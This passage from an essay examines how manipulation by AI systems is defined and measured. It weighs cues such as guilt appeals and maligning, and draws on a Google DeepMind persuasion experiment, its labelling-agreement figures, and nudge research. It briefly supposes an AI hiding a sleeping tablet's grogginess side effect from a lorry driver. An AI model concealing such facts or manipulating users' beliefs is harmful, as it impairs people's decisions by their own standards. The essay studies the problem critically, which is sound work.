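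| Othering and maligning | Attributing bad qualities to an out-group, which includes blaming people unfairly | Whether the blame is deserved |
| Appeal to guilt | Making someone feel that they have acted wrongly or harmed others, including by doing nothing | Whether the words are meant to make them feel this |

A supporter and an opponent of assisted dying can agree about false promises but may disagree about blame. If an AI says that doctors who give lethal injections have betrayed their profession, the opponent may think the doctors deserve the criticism, while the supporter will call it maligning. The definition explains "unfairly" as assigning responsibility without sufficient justification, but whether the justification is sufficient depends partly on whether the doctors did anything wrong.

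The guilt cue has the opposite problem. A butcher and a vegan could probably agree on when it is present, because the definition applies whether or not the guilt is deserved. But that also means it covers much sincere moral criticism. Telling Denny that his piano money could save several lives might count, because it could make him feel that he is doing harm by not donating. Nathan's rebuke to King David would count too. Egoists rarely need to tell people that they have wronged anyone, so a rule that excluded every argument with this cue would hamper altruists more than egoists.

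Anthropic's rule would allow an appeal to deserved guilt if it was accurate and relevant. That seems fairer to moral argument, but it brings back the dispute about when guilt is misplaced. Akbulut and colleagues' definition avoids that dispute, but it treats a just accusation like an unjust one. They were counting techniques that can threaten people's ability to deliberate, and did not propose discarding the arguments that contain them.

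Their measure of outcomes also relies on values. They use changes in belief and behaviour as a stand-in for harmful outcomes, and one of those changes is donating part of a bonus. Losing money is against a person's self-interest, at least narrowly understood, but an altruist who donated to a cause she had come to believe in might say the conversation had done her good.

The experiment also didn't include a purely moral question. Its policies ranged from police use of facial recognition to farm subsidies in India, and most of the arguments on the cards were about effects, such as wrongful arrests or job losses. Some were moral, including the claim that no Indian citizen should have to work for starvation wages. If people already agreed on every fact about assisted dying, the AI could make few false promises and invent few dangers. The cues left to count would mostly be guilt, blame and social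 pressure, the same cues that raise moral questions or include legitimate moral criticism.

The team's checks suggest that labelling is difficult even without this complication. On clear examples, the model that looked for cues matched outside experts' verdicts 94.8% of the time. On a harder set of mostly borderline cases, it matched ordinary people's labels only 57.3% of the time. In a small sample of these cases, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the experts' agreement was 0.15 with the model and −0.046 with ordinary people. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the cues are partly open to interpretation.

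Those figures don't show why people disagreed, or whether politics played a part. Older research on nudges, small changes in how choices are presented, gives some reason to suspect that politics matters. In *On the Misplaced Politics of Behavioural Policy Interventions*, David Tannenbaum, Craig Fox and Todd Rogers (2017) found that Americans considered nudges more acceptable when the examples served policies they supported. Judging a nudge acceptable isn't the same as judging it free of manipulation, but support for a policy could easily bias both judgments.

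Researchers could test this with transcripts like Google DeepMind's. They could ask supporters and opponents of assisted dying to label the same conversations for manipulation, half with arguments for legalization and half with arguments against it. If each group found more manipulation in the other side's conversations, the labels would partly reflect what people thought of the conclusions. If both groups marked the same sentences, we could trust the labels more, though a shared label wouldn't show that the argument was bad.

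### Where facts and settled aims supply a standard

The written rules work well against fraud because we can tell from the victim's own aims that something went wrong. A man who sends his savings to a caller posing as a bank official wanted to keep the money safe, and he still wants that when he finds out what happened. We need only the facts and his aim to say that the caller misled him. An egoist and an altruist can agree on this even though they would spend the money differently.

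Health advice is often similar. One of the invented sleeping tablets in Google DeepMind's experiment worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users, but left 30% of them groggy for two or three hours the next morning. If an AI hid this side effect from a lorry driver who had to set off at six, it would impair his decision by his own standards. Another customer might accept a slow morning in exchange for a good night. The AI only needs to tell both of them about the side effect, which it can do without knowing whose priorities are better.

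We can use a voter's aims to judge some attempts to influence her, but not others. When the polling station closes and whether a candidate voted to cap rents are matters of fact. A tenant who wants lower rents can use both facts, though she may still need evidence about whether a cap would help. But a campaign may persuade her to care less about rent and more about the sanctity of life. Her old aims then count against the change and her new ones count in its favour, so we can't use either to judge it without deciding which should have authority.

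The same difference appears within the experiment. The finance participants were trying to maximize profit over five years, and if the funds were real, someone could eventually check which one had earned more. A person who turned against facial recognition might have learned about wrongful arrests or come to value privacy more, and the 0-to-100 scale would record the same change either way. Researchers could separate these changes by also asking people how often the technology misidentifies someone, and how many wrongful arrests they would accept to catch one murderer. They could check the first answer against police records, but not the second. A person who revised the second answer after talking to the AI might have been manipulated, or might have thought about the question properly for the first time.
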